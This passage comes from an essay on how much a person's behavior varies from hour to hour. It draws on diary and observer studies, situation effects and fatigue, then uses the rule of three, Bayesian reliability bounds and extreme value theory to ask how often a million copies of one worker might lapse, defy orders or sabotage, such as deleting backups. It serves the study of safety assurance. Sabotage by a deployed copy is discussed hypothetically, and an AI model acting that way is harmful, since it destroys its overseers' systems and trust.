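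Location-scale models also leave random error and real change mixed together in the residual variance. They can also fail when ratings sit at the bottom of the scale. In one of the ten datasets, some participants' ratings of sadness, anger or loneliness never changed in six days, and the estimated correlation between people's average negative emotion and their variability was close to 1. The researchers left that dataset out of their main results.

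### What observers saw

Even an accurate self-rating might describe a feeling more than an action. A worker who is irritated with herself may call herself "disorganized" after half an hour of good work. In the experiment with longer questionnaires, the added length reduced the variability of mood but not of extraversion. This is a small piece of evidence against the concern, because if extraversion ratings measured only mood, their variability should have shrunk too.

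Observers' ratings are better evidence than self-reports. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, brought 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions each and had 183 observers rate their behavior. That is about 1,940 hours of behavior if everyone attended every session. The study addressed two doubts about the earlier diary research.

Even when researchers controlled the situations in a laboratory, the measures describing each person's distribution of behavior were highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80. The consistency therefore came from the people themselves. Someone's average conscientiousness doesn't stay the same from week to week only because their job keeps making the same demands.

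The other doubt was whether the large variation within each person existed only in people's minds. It did not, since most of the variability that observers recorded was also within people. This held even though the participants' behavior affected others, which should have given the participants a reason to control themselves.

The two results are arithmetically consistent. If the correlation of 0.80 compares averages over ten sessions with those over the other ten, running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives a correlation of about 0.29 between single sessions. In the simplest model, that puts 71% of the variance within people, close to the 69% in the earlier invented example.

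Observers make errors too. If a strict observer rates someone on Monday and a lenient one on Tuesday, the person will seem to have changed. A stronger test is whether two observers' ratings of the same person rise and fall together, because independent errors would not.

Eranda Jayawickreme ran a study of this kind with Fleeson and others, which he describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants took part in 22 activities, including bingo, Twister, telling embarrassing stories and discussing dilemmas in medical ethics. After each one, they rated their own behavior, and two observers rated it using the same words. When participants reported a change from one activity to the next, the observers tended to report it as well.

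The agreement remained after the researchers allowed for the possibility that observers simply expected everyone to be chatty during a game. Observers tracked changes in extraversion, conscientiousness and openness better than changes in emotional stability and agreeableness. That makes sense if worry and irritation are easier to hide than talkativeness or sloppy work.

### Do people still vary as much as they differ?

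Random error is the most direct objection to this comparison. The table shows how the example with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, and the published range of intraclass correlations, would change if only 70% of the within-person variance were real and the between-person variance stayed the same.

| Data | Measured intraclass correlation | Within-person SD as a multiple of between-person SD, measured | The same after correction |
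|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work, lowest | 0.18 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Invented example | 0.31 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Earlier work, highest | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Daily-life study, Bauditz and colleagues, lowest | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Daily-life study, Bauditz and colleagues, highest | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

With the earlier figures, people still vary more in their own behavior than they differ from one another. In the invented example, reliability would have to fall below 44% before the differences between people became larger than the variation within them. With the 2026 daily-life figures, the correction reverses the result for extraversion, the lowest of the five, so that on every trait people differ from one another more than they vary. A safer summary of the research is therefore that people vary about as much as they differ from one another, not more, though even this won't hold for every trait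 in every group.

With the corrected standard deviation of 0.75, a worker is still at least 0.75 points below their own average about 16% of the time.

Self-reports are still almost the only evidence for the exact size of the spread in everyday life, for the claim that people pass through nearly all levels of every trait, and for the finding that Italian office workers often moved from high to low conscientiousness within a day. Observers in laboratories have confirmed that most variation in behavior lies within people and that changes in conscientiousness are visible to others, but many careless half hours at work probably go unobserved.

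The evidence is weaker for agreeableness, the trait closest to compliance, because observers were less able to track how it changed. A person can follow an instruction politely while resenting it, and an observer who rates only the behavior would rate that person as cooperative for that hour.

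## What makes the same person act differently at different moments?

Most of the variability in people's behavior seems to be real, so something must be causing it. If a worker is careless only when she is tired or when somebody has been rude to her, her employer can let her rest and keep rude people away, but if nobody knows what makes her careless, the employer can only count how often it happens.

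### Whole trait theory

A density distribution shows how often a person is careless but not why. In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) therefore divide a trait into two parts, which together make up the "whole trait". The descriptive part is the distribution, and the explanatory part is whatever produces each state in it. They propose that the explanatory part consists of social-cognitive mechanisms, which are the ways people interpret what is happening, what they expect from it and what they want.

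Two workers can have the same distribution of behavior for different reasons. One might be careless when bored and the other when frightened. They could look identical in two weeks of phone surveys, but a more interesting job would help only the bored one.

Ana, the worker from the earlier examples, averages 5.1 out of 7 on conscientiousness. At nine o'clock a colleague sends her a list of invoices to check. She reads the message as a request from someone who trusts her, and she wants to get the list right. She slept well, and she habitually ticks off each line as she goes. She would rate her conscientiousness during that half hour a 6.

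At eleven the same colleague sends another list and mentions that the last one had a mistake. Ana takes this as an accusation, and now she mainly wants to be done with the list. She is also hungry and annoyed, and she tends to pick up her phone when annoyed. She skims the invoices, and an honest rating would be a 3.

The task hardly changed between nine and eleven, but her interpretation, goal and mood did, and those changes triggered a different habit. If she had read the second message as a useful warning, she might have checked the second list more carefully than the first.

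### If this, then that

Psychologists call a regular link between a kind of situation and a person's behavior a situation-behavior contingency. A simple version looks like this:

state = usual level + b × (situation − usual situation) + remainder

The situation here is measured by a rating, such as how strongly Ana feels, from 1 to 7, that work needs to be done. The number b is how much her state changes for each point on that rating. The remainder is everything else. If it is unrelated to the situation, the situation adds b² × (variance of the situation) to the variance of her states.

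Suppose Ana's b is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.4, their situations vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, and everything else contributes a variance of 0.72 for each of them. The situation then adds 0.09 to Ana's variance and 0.36 to Ben's, which is four times as much even though Ben is only twice as reactive. Ana's total standard deviation is 0.90 and Ben's is 1.04.

Fleeson tested this idea in his 2001 studies by checking whether people's extraversion varied with two cues, the time of day and the number of other people present. It varied with both, so the variability wasn't just noise. Some people reacted more strongly to the cues than others. Their extraversion was also more variable, as the arithmetic for Ana and Ben would suggest.

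These cues have the advantage of hardly depending on interpretation, since two people in a room will agree on the time and on how many others are there. But extraversion is an easy case, because it is hard to be talkative alone. We can learn little about what makes someone diligent from the link between extraversion and company.

In a 2007 follow-up, Fleeson had participants describe psychological features of their situations along with their own behavior. Their states again varied with the situation, and people again differed in how they responded to the same feature. So even if an employer learns that deadlines make most people careful, the employer can't assume that they will make a particular candidate careful.

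### The situation or the person's view of it?

Ana's bad half hour could have come from what her colleague wrote or from how she read it. Researchers call what a person encounters "situation contact" and how the person interprets it "situation construal". Diary reports mix the two, so someone who reports being irritable in hostile company may keep meeting hostile people, or may see hostility where others don't.

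Bauditz and colleagues designed two studies to help separate them. In the laboratory study, research assistants ran weekly Zoom discussions from a fixed protocol, so everyone faced much the same situation. The first three meetings were friendly, and the later ones dealt with moral dilemmas. In the daily-life study, people went wherever they liked and reported where they were, whom they were with and what they were doing. In both studies, participants rated the situation on eight scales, including duty ("work needs to be done"), positivity and negativity.

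The links between these ratings and people's states were about equally strong in both settings, averaging 0.095 in the laboratory and 0.089 in daily life on a scale where 1 is a perfect link. The pattern was also similar, with a correlation of 0.89 between the laboratory and daily-life figures across the 40 links the two studies shared. Because the links remained when everyone faced the same situation, Bauditz and colleagues concluded that they came mainly from construal.

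But the situation was less constant in the laboratory than this reasoning requires, because before each meeting participants rated whatever they had just been doing. If a student arrived from a bad exam and then enjoyed the discussion, contact would produce a link between situation and state.

Asking one person for both ratings at the same moment also creates a problem. A bad mood could make someone see the discussion as tense and also make them unfriendly, with neither causing the other. Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier work in which several links of this kind weakened or vanished once researchers took mood into account. They also cite a study in which an observer who was present rated the situation, and participants' own ratings predicted their states better than the observer's did. That result fits the construal explanation, but it would also fit a mood that affected all of the participant's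 ratings.

Still, the interpretation can't be the full explanation, because the same interpretation went with different behavior in different settings. Duty is the clearest example. When people felt more strongly than usual that something needed doing, they rated themselves as more conscientious than usual if they were working, but less conscientious than usual if they were relaxing. A likely reason is that someone who watches television while feeling that work needs to be done is putting it off.

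Such reversals can hide a real effect. If b is +0.2 at work and −0.2 on the sofa, a researcher who pools equal numbers of moments from each will find no link, even though an employer would care only about the effect at work.

The links for duty were unusually changeable, while those for positivity and negativity were much the same wherever people were. Bauditz and colleagues tested 450 possible effects of company, place or activity on the links, and 158 were statistically significant. Company made the most difference and activity the least.

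Most of these effects were small. In daily life, the estimates of b ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 in absolute value on seven-point scales. Even with b at 0.21, a change from "not at all" to "totally" on a situation scale would move a person's state by only about 1.3 points, and a more ordinary 2-point change would move it by 0.4. Ana's drop from 6 to 3 is much larger than either.

Each person's situations varied a great deal, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the weak links between situations and behavior. About 89% of the variance in perceived duty lay within people, compared with roughly half of the variance in their states.

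### Asking people to behave better

All of these results are correlations, and changing something and seeing what happens is a better way to find a cause. Leikas (2026) did this in *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states* with 74 people, most of them full-time students, recruited through four Finnish universities. Participants reported their behavior four times a day from Monday to Thursday for three weeks. The first week was a baseline. In the second, participants got a text message each morning asking them to do something kind, compassionate or unselfish when they got the chance. In the third, the message asked them to do something responsible and careful.

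The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. For the two weeks with requests, it includes only reports made after the person had done that day's good deed.

| Self-rating | Baseline week | Kindness week | Responsibility week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.43 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.82 |

Agreeableness rose by 0.17 points in the kindness week and conscientiousness by 0.25 in the responsibility week, about a quarter and a third of the standard deviation of all the baseline reports. A researcher's request by text message can apparently change people's behavior a little, and an employer who pays a salary could probably change it more.

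But the table shows that agreeableness was almost as high in the week when nobody asked for kindness. Perhaps responsible deeds are often kind ones, or the first request had a lasting effect, or people rated themselves more favorably as the study went on. Every participant had the weeks in the same order, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. The evidence is stronger for conscientiousness, which rose by a further 0.15 points in the week when the message asked for it.

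The timing of the reports causes another problem. Leikas had planned to compare people before and after each deed, but many had already done it by the first survey of the day. Only 42 people in the kindness week and 31 in the responsibility week gave any "before" ratings. Those ratings were below baseline, at 3.08 for agreeableness and 3.36 for conscientiousness. It seems more plausible that people did their deed when they were already in a helpful or diligent state than that the request made them worse until they complied. If so, the "after" reports left out some of their worse moments, and the true effects are smaller than the table suggests.

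After the responsibility request, conscientiousness rose by about the same amount whatever a person's trait level. After the kindness request, agreeable behavior rose more among people who were already agreeable, and the slope linking trait agreeableness to agreeable behavior increased from 0.15 to 0.55. The most agreeable participants also felt less stressed after their kind act than in the baseline week, while the less agreeable felt more stressed. Leikas compares this added stress to the strain that customer service workers feel when they have to fake friendliness.

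This could give an employer some encouragement about diligence, but less about compliance. Reluctant people who are told to be pleasant may act less pleasantly than willing people told the same thing, and may resent it more. But the effects were modest, and doing a small kindness is very different from obeying an unwelcome order.

### Causes that last for hours or days

A rude message can change someone's behavior within a minute. Tiredness, low mood, illness and grudges build up and fade slowly, so they make bad hours cluster. An employer can more easily cover for a worker who is careless for one random hour in ten than for one who is careless for two whole days every month, even though the total number of careless hours is the same.

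Fatigue varies enough within a person to be a candidate. In Leikas's data, about 21% of the variance in tiredness lay between people. The within-person standard deviation was about 0.93 points on the five-point scale, nearly twice the between-person standard deviation of 0.49. Tiredness was measured with a single question, so some of the within-person variation is measurement error. A larger share of the variance lay between people for positive mood (41%) and stress (50%).

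Whether fatigue causes carelessness is harder to establish. Earlier diary studies that Leikas reviews found that people feel less tired and in a better mood when they are behaving more conscientiously than usual. But the behavior could be causing the feelings, since finishing a job is more pleasant than putting it off. Experiments have shown that behavior can change mood. For example, people asked to act in a more extraverted way usually end up feeling better, whether or not they are extraverts.

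Measuring the possible cause on one day and the behavior on the next helps with this problem, because today's carelessness can't have caused yesterday's argument. Timothy Judge and colleagues did this in their 2014 study *What I Experienced Yesterday Is Who I Am Today*, which followed employees over ten working days. Employees' motivation and their dealings with colleagues on one day, including helping and conflict, predicted how their states departed from their own averages on the next. A bad week at home could still cause both an argument one day and carelessness the next, so the time lag makes a causal reading more likely without proving it.

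Data from the Italian office workers described earlier give a rough estimate of how much the slow causes could matter. The estimated correlation of 0.28 between their conscientiousness in one survey and the next partly reflects lasting differences between employees. Suppose those differences make up 18% of all the variance, the lowest published figure. That leaves 10% for moods, illnesses and everything else that lasts from one survey to the next. The other 82% of the variance lies within people, so the slow causes would account for 0.10 ÷ 0.82, or about 12%, of that.

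If the effect of a typical mood has faded by half by the next survey, the true share would be twice as large, about 24%. If employees differ more from one another than I assumed, the share would be smaller and could be close to zero. This calculation would also count an all-day task as a slow cause, although the task is part of the situation.

### How much is left over?

We can use these figures to roughly divide the variation within one person into a part tied to the situation, a part tied to inner conditions that change more slowly, and a remainder.

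The average link between one perception of the situation and one state is about 0.09, and squaring it gives the share of variance explained, roughly 1%. Eight unrelated perceptions of that strength would together explain 6% or 7%. Real perceptions overlap, which lowers the total, but some links are much stronger than average, which raises it. An estimate of 5% to 10% for the situation as a whole seems reasonable.

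| Part of the variation within a person | Rough share |
|---|---|
| The situation, as the person sees it | 5% to 10% |
| Slower conditions such as mood and fatigue | up to 25% |
| Unexplained remainder | at least 65% |

The numbers come from different groups of people and different traits, so they are only a guide. The first two parts also overlap, since a tired person may see more hostility in a message. Removing the overlap would make the remainder larger.

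Part of the remainder is measurement error. Bauditz and colleagues estimated the reliability of changes within a person in daily life at 0.66 to 0.83, depending on the trait, based on how well the questions for each trait agreed with one another. Error would then make up 17% to 34% of the variation within a person. Even if the situation, the slow causes and error all have their largest shares, about 30% of the variation is real behavior that none of them accounts for. With mid-range figures, this unexplained share is more than half.

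Unexplained variation need not be random. Bauditz and colleagues didn't ask people what they were trying to achieve, and goals are central to whole trait theory. Ana's wish to get the list off her desk would have counted as unexplained variation, as would a headache, a half-remembered argument or a worry about money. Some of the variation may also be chance, with no cause that anyone could find by asking. The difference would matter for a copied worker because the employer might be able to control the causes but not the chance variation.

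### Does the theory predict anything?

One could object that whole trait theory only redescribes the variation. If Ana skims the invoices and a psychologist explains that her distribution of states includes some careless ones, the psychologist has only repeated that Ana is sometimes careless. Adding that "social-cognitive mechanisms" produced the state explains little unless someone can identify those mechanisms and predict when they will produce it again.

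Fleeson and Jayawickreme have a partial answer, because they treat the distribution as a description that needs a separate explanation. Their last main point is that researchers "should" identify the mechanisms that produce Big Five states, which reads to me more like a research program than a finished theory. The objection is therefore fair about how much the theory explained in 2015, but it doesn't show that the program is bad.

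Several researchers have tried to explain the mechanisms. In 2010, Stephen Read and colleagues built neural network models with two motivational systems, one for approaching rewards and one for avoiding threats. Varying the settings of these systems and the situations they responded to produced both the broad structure of the Big Five and variation from moment to moment. This shows that a fairly simple mechanism could generate the patterns psychologists observe, though people's minds may produce them differently.

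Wilt and Revelle (2022), in *It's About Time*, discuss how computational models of this general kind could explain both consistency and change over time. Ratchford and Jayawickreme (2025), in *Connecting theories of personality dynamics and mental computational processes*, argue that mental computations help drive people's states, and that whole trait theory can help explain how passing motives turn into lasting traits. Their short commentary proposes a direction for research but doesn't test it.

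Blum and colleagues (2021) model the link between situation and behavior as an S-shaped curve, because behavior has a lower and an upper limit. In the middle of the curve, a small change in the situation can alter behavior greatly, while near the ends it has little effect. The model therefore predicts that people with extreme traits vary less than people with moderate traits. But ceiling effects would produce the same pattern, so ordinary questionnaires are a poor way to test this prediction.

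A direct test would be to fit a model to Ana's first week of reports and use it to predict each hour of her second week. The model would have to do better than guessing 5.1 every time. Knowing causes that explain 10% of her variance would reduce the typical error only from 0.90 to 0.85 points. Knowing causes that explain 35%, the most that the rough division above allows, would reduce it to 0.73. An employer with such a model would know somewhat better which mornings to worry about, but would still often be surprised. Nearly all the hours in the test would be ordinary, so a model could pass without predicting a single very bad hour.

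## Can everyday data tell us how likely a person's rarest states are?

Two weeks of phone surveys can show an employer how often Ana is a little careless. To run a million copies of her, the employer also needs to know how often she has extremely rare hours, such as one in which she might delete the backups. Estimating this from her standard deviation assumes that her rarest hours follow the same curve as her ordinary ones, and showing that they do takes much more evidence than a survey can supply.

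### What a rating of 1 means

Fleeson found that people pass through nearly all levels of every trait, but those levels are only the points on a rating scale, so the finding is not evidence about extreme behavior. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who spends Sunday afternoon on the sofa can honestly rate their conscientiousness as 1. A clerk who walks out and leaves the safe open would also have to choose 1, because the scale has nothing lower.

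The questions are mild too. *Personality Traits and Further Training* lists the items in a well-established short personality questionnaire. The two for conscientiousness are "tends to be lazy" and "does a thorough job". Those for agreeableness cover finding fault with others, being generally trusting, and being considerate and kind. None of them covers refusing an instruction or damaging an employer's property. This questionnaire measures traits, but diary studies use much the same vocabulary to measure states, such as "disorganized, careless", which the Italian office workers rated.

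A saboteur might even score high on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Someone who spends half an hour deleting the backups in the right order, hiding the evidence and staying pleasant to colleagues has been self-disciplined and agreeable throughout. So defiance need not lie at the low end of either scale, and a perfect record of someone's conscientiousness could miss it.

The surveys are much more informative about slackness. In the invented table, one of the 70 reports (1.4%) was at level 2. At that rate, about 570,000 of the 40 million hours that a million copies work in a week would be very careless. One report is too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to nearly 8%. But even 0.04% would mean more than 14,000 such hours a week. Some of the low ratings must be errors, and some are from weekends, but an employer should still expect some copies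 to be slack every day.

### When nothing has happened yet

Surgeons faced a version of the employer's problem in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was booming and some reported long series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, pointed out that a recorded complication rate of zero is compatible with a real risk. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

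The rule follows from the chance of a clean record, which for n independent cases is again (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean record | Observations | Upper limit on the rate | Events that limit allows in a week of a million copies |
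|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts a day for two weeks | 70 | 4.3% | 1.7 million |
| A hundred reports | 100 | 3% | 1.2 million |
| Ten prompts a day for a year | 3,650 | 1 in 1,200 | 33,000 |
| Every hour of a 40-year career | 80,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1,500 |
| Three million reports | 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 40 |

At five prompts a day, collecting the data for the last row would take about 1,640 years. These are upper limits, and in every row the true number of events could be zero.

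Real diaries are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Reports from the same bad week are not independent, so 70 of them provide less information than 70 independent reports would. People also ignore some prompts. In *Capturing affective states in everyday life* (Limberger, Störkel and colleagues, 2026), phones prompted 353 young adults in Germany every 40 to 100 minutes for a week, and participants answered about 80% of the time. Somebody in the middle of a furious argument seems less likely than usual to stop and fill in a survey. If the worst hours fall mainly in the missing 20%, a diary with no extreme states in it is only weak evidence that none occurred.

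Engineers face the same problem with machines. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure if they ran one unit, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. By the same formula, a million units would take a little over a year. An employer with a million copies could therefore collect enough data to estimate the rate of sabotage, but only after some copies had committed it.

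### What to believe after a clean career

A 95% limit is not a forecast, and an employer would probably prefer one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive one for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no idea what that rate is. The chance that the program survives another t hours is then

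t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 80,000 hours without an event there is an even chance of another 80,000 without one. Those additional hours would take one person a second career, but a million copies would work them in just under five minutes. The copies' chance of finishing the first week without an event would be 0.2%.

That forecast is too pessimistic to take literally, because it depends heavily on how one represents having "no idea". Littlewood and Strigini's version treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, including absurdly high ones. Another common choice, which gives low rates more weight, raises the chance of a clean first week to about 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different such choices can give conflicting advice. It says "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using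 whatever real information is available.

The obvious source of real information is how often other employees do such things. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 100 has a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of sabotage and that everyone else would never do it. The average rate is then 1 in 10 million per hour, or four acts a week from a million copies each working 40 hours a week. But because all the copies come from one template, there is a 99% chance of no sabotage and a 1% chance of about 400 acts a week.

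A clean career is then only weak evidence of safety. A potential saboteur with those odds has a 45% chance of reaching retirement without an incident, so a clean record over 80,000 hours would lower the chance that the employer has copied a potential saboteur only from 1% to about 0.45%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software. Someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the software meets that requirement before the test begins.

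### The same spread with different tails

An employer with too few bad events to study might fit a curve to the ordinary ones. Suppose the employer knows Ana's average and standard deviation exactly. If her states follow a bell curve, the chance of one at least five standard deviations below her average is about 3 in 10 million.

A Student t curve with five degrees of freedom looks much like a bell curve, with one peak and two symmetrical sides, but its tails thin out more slowly. When both curves have the same standard deviation, the chance of a state more than five standard deviations above a person's average is about 7 in 10,000 under the t curve, roughly 2,300 times as high as under the bell curve.

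| Distance below average | Bell curve | Student t, same standard deviation | Copy-hours a week, bell curve | Copy-hours a week, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.5% | 910,000 | 990,000 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.59% | 54,000 | 230,000 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.18% | 1,300 | 71,000 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.07% | 11 | 27,000 |

The curves give nearly the same estimates at two standard deviations, where a survey has some data, but very different ones at five, where it has none. Ana's 70 reports would hardly help to choose between them, because even if the t curve is right, about two-thirds of records that long would contain no report more than three standard deviations below average.

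A longer survey on the same scale would also be limited by the scale's minimum score of 1. Ana averages 5.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so a state five standard deviations below her average would score 0.6, which the scale can't record.

### A person with two regimes

Both curves treat Ana's worst hours as unusually large versions of her ordinary ups and downs. She might instead have a second way of being that she hardly ever enters, because of a fever, a rage or a psychotic episode. Statisticians describe this as a mixture of two distributions. If she spends a share w of her hours in the rare regime, the chance of an extreme state is

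(1 − w) × (chance in the usual regime) + w × (chance in the rare regime)

If w is 1 in 10,000, the rare regime takes up eight hours of an 80,000-hour career, or one terrible working day. Suppose her usual hours follow a bell curve, and her average drops by five standard deviations that day, with the same spread. Half of that day's hours are then at least five standard deviations below her usual average. The overall chance of such an hour is about 5 in 100,000, nearly 200 times what the bell curve alone implies. A million copies would have about 2,000 such hours a week if they entered the rare regime as often as she does.

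A two-week study covers 10 of her 10,000 working days, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the terrible one. Her summary statistics would not reveal it either, because the rare regime raises her true standard deviation by about a tenth of one percent and her true kurtosis from 3 to about 3.06. Even a diary study that ran for years could not distinguish a kurtosis of 3.06 from 3, so an employer who wanted to copy someone with a low kurtosis could not use such a study to rule her out.

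A change of conviction is harder to forecast. If Ana decides at 45 that her employer is doing serious harm, she may defy instructions for the rest of her career. Her first 20 years of reports would predate that decision, and w would not be a fixed share of her hours.

### What extreme value theory can supply

Statisticians have a standard method for estimating events worse than any on record, which they use for floods, storms and financial crashes. TU Delft's *Extreme Value Analysis*, a textbook chapter, starts from the difficulty with ordinary curves, which is that nobody can validate them where no data exist. Extreme value theory offers a reason for choosing one kind of curve for the tail. Take only the observations beyond some far threshold and measure how far beyond it each one goes. For a very wide range of distributions, these excesses come closer and closer to a single family of curves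 as the threshold moves outward:

chance that an excess is greater than y = (1 + ξ × y ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of an excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy, like that of a Student t curve. When ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−y ÷ σ), which falls much faster. When ξ is below zero, an excess cannot be larger than a fixed limit.

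This is attractive because an employer would not need to know the shape of Ana's whole distribution. Suppose she gives 1,000 reports over 200 days on a scale with no floor. The worst 50 are below 3.6, and σ is 0.4 points. The employer wants to know the chance of a state at 0.6, which is 3 points lower.

| Shape ξ | Chance of a state at or below 0.6 | Copy-hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | zero | 0 |
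| 0 | 3 in 100,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 5 in 10,000 | 20,000 |

With 50 excesses, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14, so the values of ξ in all three rows are within its margin of error. After 200 days of surveys, the employer could not tell whether such hours are impossible or happen thousands of times a week.

Hydrologists get useful answers partly because they extrapolate less far beyond their data. In an example from the Smith Institute, 30 years of data are used to estimate the level that a river or sea reaches once in 100 years, which extends the record by a factor of about three. Extrapolating from 1,000 reports to 40 million copy-hours extends the data by a factor of 40,000.

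The method also depends on measuring the right thing. Road safety researchers use the method to estimate crash rates from near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses time to collision, which is how long two vehicles have before they hit each other if they keep the same speed and direction. Near misses have small values, and a crash has a value of zero or less. The researchers fit the curve to the near misses and extend it to zero, so they can estimate crash rates without any crash records.

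Even there, *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states that extrapolating to unobserved levels requires assuming that the process is smooth enough. If Ana has a rare second regime and never entered it during the survey, all 50 of her worst reports come from her usual regime, and extreme value theory would describe the tail of the wrong distribution. On a real seven-point scale, where ratings pile up at 1, a fitted curve might also suggest that Ana has no states worse than 1, only because the questionnaire has no lower option.

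### What published records show about the shape

The distribution of measured emotions is often far from a bell curve. In Limberger and colleagues' data from young adults, all nine negative emotions had a long upper tail. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and the Student t curve above has a kurtosis of 9, while "irritated" had about 7 and "guilty" about 31. If irritation is that heavy-tailed, the employer should expect far more furious copies than a bell curve predicts.

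These numbers may be misleading. They appear to pool all the participants, so a few people who are often very irritable could produce the tail even if no one has rare outbursts. Most answers were also "not at all", and about 31% of participants gave the same answer for "suspicious" all week. When nearly everyone answers at the bottom of the scale, even an occasional 4 counts as extreme.

The same people answered a second set of questions during the same week, on sliders between opposites such as "discontent" and "content". Those answers were much closer to a bell curve, with kurtosis between about 2 and 4. The researchers also analyzed 51 women who frequently injured themselves. Their ratings of "afraid" averaged 25 out of 100 instead of 4, and the skew was 0.9 instead of 4.4. So the measured shape depends heavily on the wording and on how close a person's average is to the end of the scale.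 An employer can learn rather little from it about the shape of the underlying feeling.

Distributions calculated separately for each person are more relevant. *Multimodality and Skewness in Emotion Time Series* (2023) analyzed data from 835 people in seven studies and found that skewed distributions and distributions with more than one peak were very common. Negative emotions were more skewed in longer records. Rare, extreme states that short records miss would produce this pattern, but longer studies may also differ from shorter ones in their participants and questions.

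Long records of one person would be the best evidence, but the available ones are short. One of the two students whom Gori and colleagues followed gave about 75 reports, with ratings from 3.5 of his own standard deviations below average to 3.9 above. He answered 30 questions each time, or about 2,250 in total. If the range covers all of them, a bell curve would produce about one answer at least 3.5 standard deviations from average, and would have about a one-in-five chance of producing any at 3.9 or beyond. His ratings therefore only faintly suggest heavy tails, and they cover feelings and self-descriptions in general, not bad behavior.

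A second peak would be a sign of a second regime, but the evidence conflicts. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found two peaks in only 4.9% of distributions from point scales and 7.5% of those from sliders. Some theorists nevertheless allow for two peaks in their models. The usual model of mood, in which feelings drift and get pulled back toward an average, can produce only bell curves. *The Affective Ising Model* presents an alternative that can produce skew and two peaks, and compares the two models on 685 sets of diary data.

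Depression seems to be a case of two regimes. *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* classified the symptom records of 66% of 178 patients as having two peaks, and some patients' symptoms seemed to switch on and off. That percentage is probably too high, because the study used a coefficient that also rises with skew. An exponential curve has only one peak but scores just above the study's cutoff of 0.55.

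*Testing frameworks for personalizing bipolar disorder* could not reject the hypothesis that the distribution of a patient's bimonthly symptom scores has a single peak, even though bipolar disorder is practically defined by distinct episodes. This could mean that the episodes shade into ordinary mood more than people think, or that the scores were too sparse to separate them. Either way, finding one peak in a healthy employee's survey scores hardly rules out a separate state that lasts one day in 40 years.

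### More of the same, or something different?

So it matters a great deal whether a person's extreme acts are an extension of their everyday variation. Road safety researchers mostly assume that crashes are an extension of ordinary traffic. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) puts all encounters between road users on one spectrum, with collisions at the extreme end. Lapses at work are plausibly similar. Ana can skim one invoice, skim ten, or approve the whole pile unread, and tiredness or boredom could explain all three. For lapses, a curve fitted to ordinary hours therefore gives a reasonable first guess at how likely the more extreme ones are, at least those slightly beyond the data.

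Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually fails because a specific and non-obvious combination of events occurs, rather than because of too much of some identifiable stress. Engineers therefore cannot assume that behavior changes smoothly from the tested cases to the untested ones.

Much defiance seems to come from a rare situation rather than an unusual state of mind. An accountant who refuses to falsify a safety report may be rested, calm and as conscientious as usual that morning. Her earlier ratings would not have drifted toward refusal, because nobody had asked her to falsify anything before. Covert sabotage might likewise need a grievance, access to an important system and an hour alone.

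Some defiance does build up gradually. A worker may grumble, then work slowly, then refuse. If researchers asked people how close they had come to refusing an instruction that day, they would have a measure something like time to collision, and extreme value theory might be useful for this kind of defiance. The usual personality items don't measure how close people come to refusing.

For the other kind, an employer could estimate each ingredient separately. Suppose Ana has a serious grievance in 1 hour out of 1,000, access to the backups in 1 out of 100, and nobody nearby in 1 out of 10. A year of observation would give a rough estimate of each rate, and if the three are independent, they coincide in one hour in a million. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence in engineering, where parts that look independent tend to fail together because something in their surroundings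 affects them all. Similarly, a grievance could easily be the reason Ana stays late when the office is empty. If she is always alone when she has one, all three coincide in one hour in 100,000. The employer would still not know how often she would act on the grievance.

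## How often do reliable people lapse or refuse at work?

An employer can't learn from personality ratings how often Ana would botch a safety check or refuse an order, so it might do better to look at how often people in demanding jobs have done such things. Any such rate needs a definition and a denominator. One mistake a month is a lower rate for someone who works 80 hours a week than for someone who works 55. The records of careless mistakes are fairly good, but those of defiance are poor and give no usable rate of sabotage.

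### Attention after too little sleep

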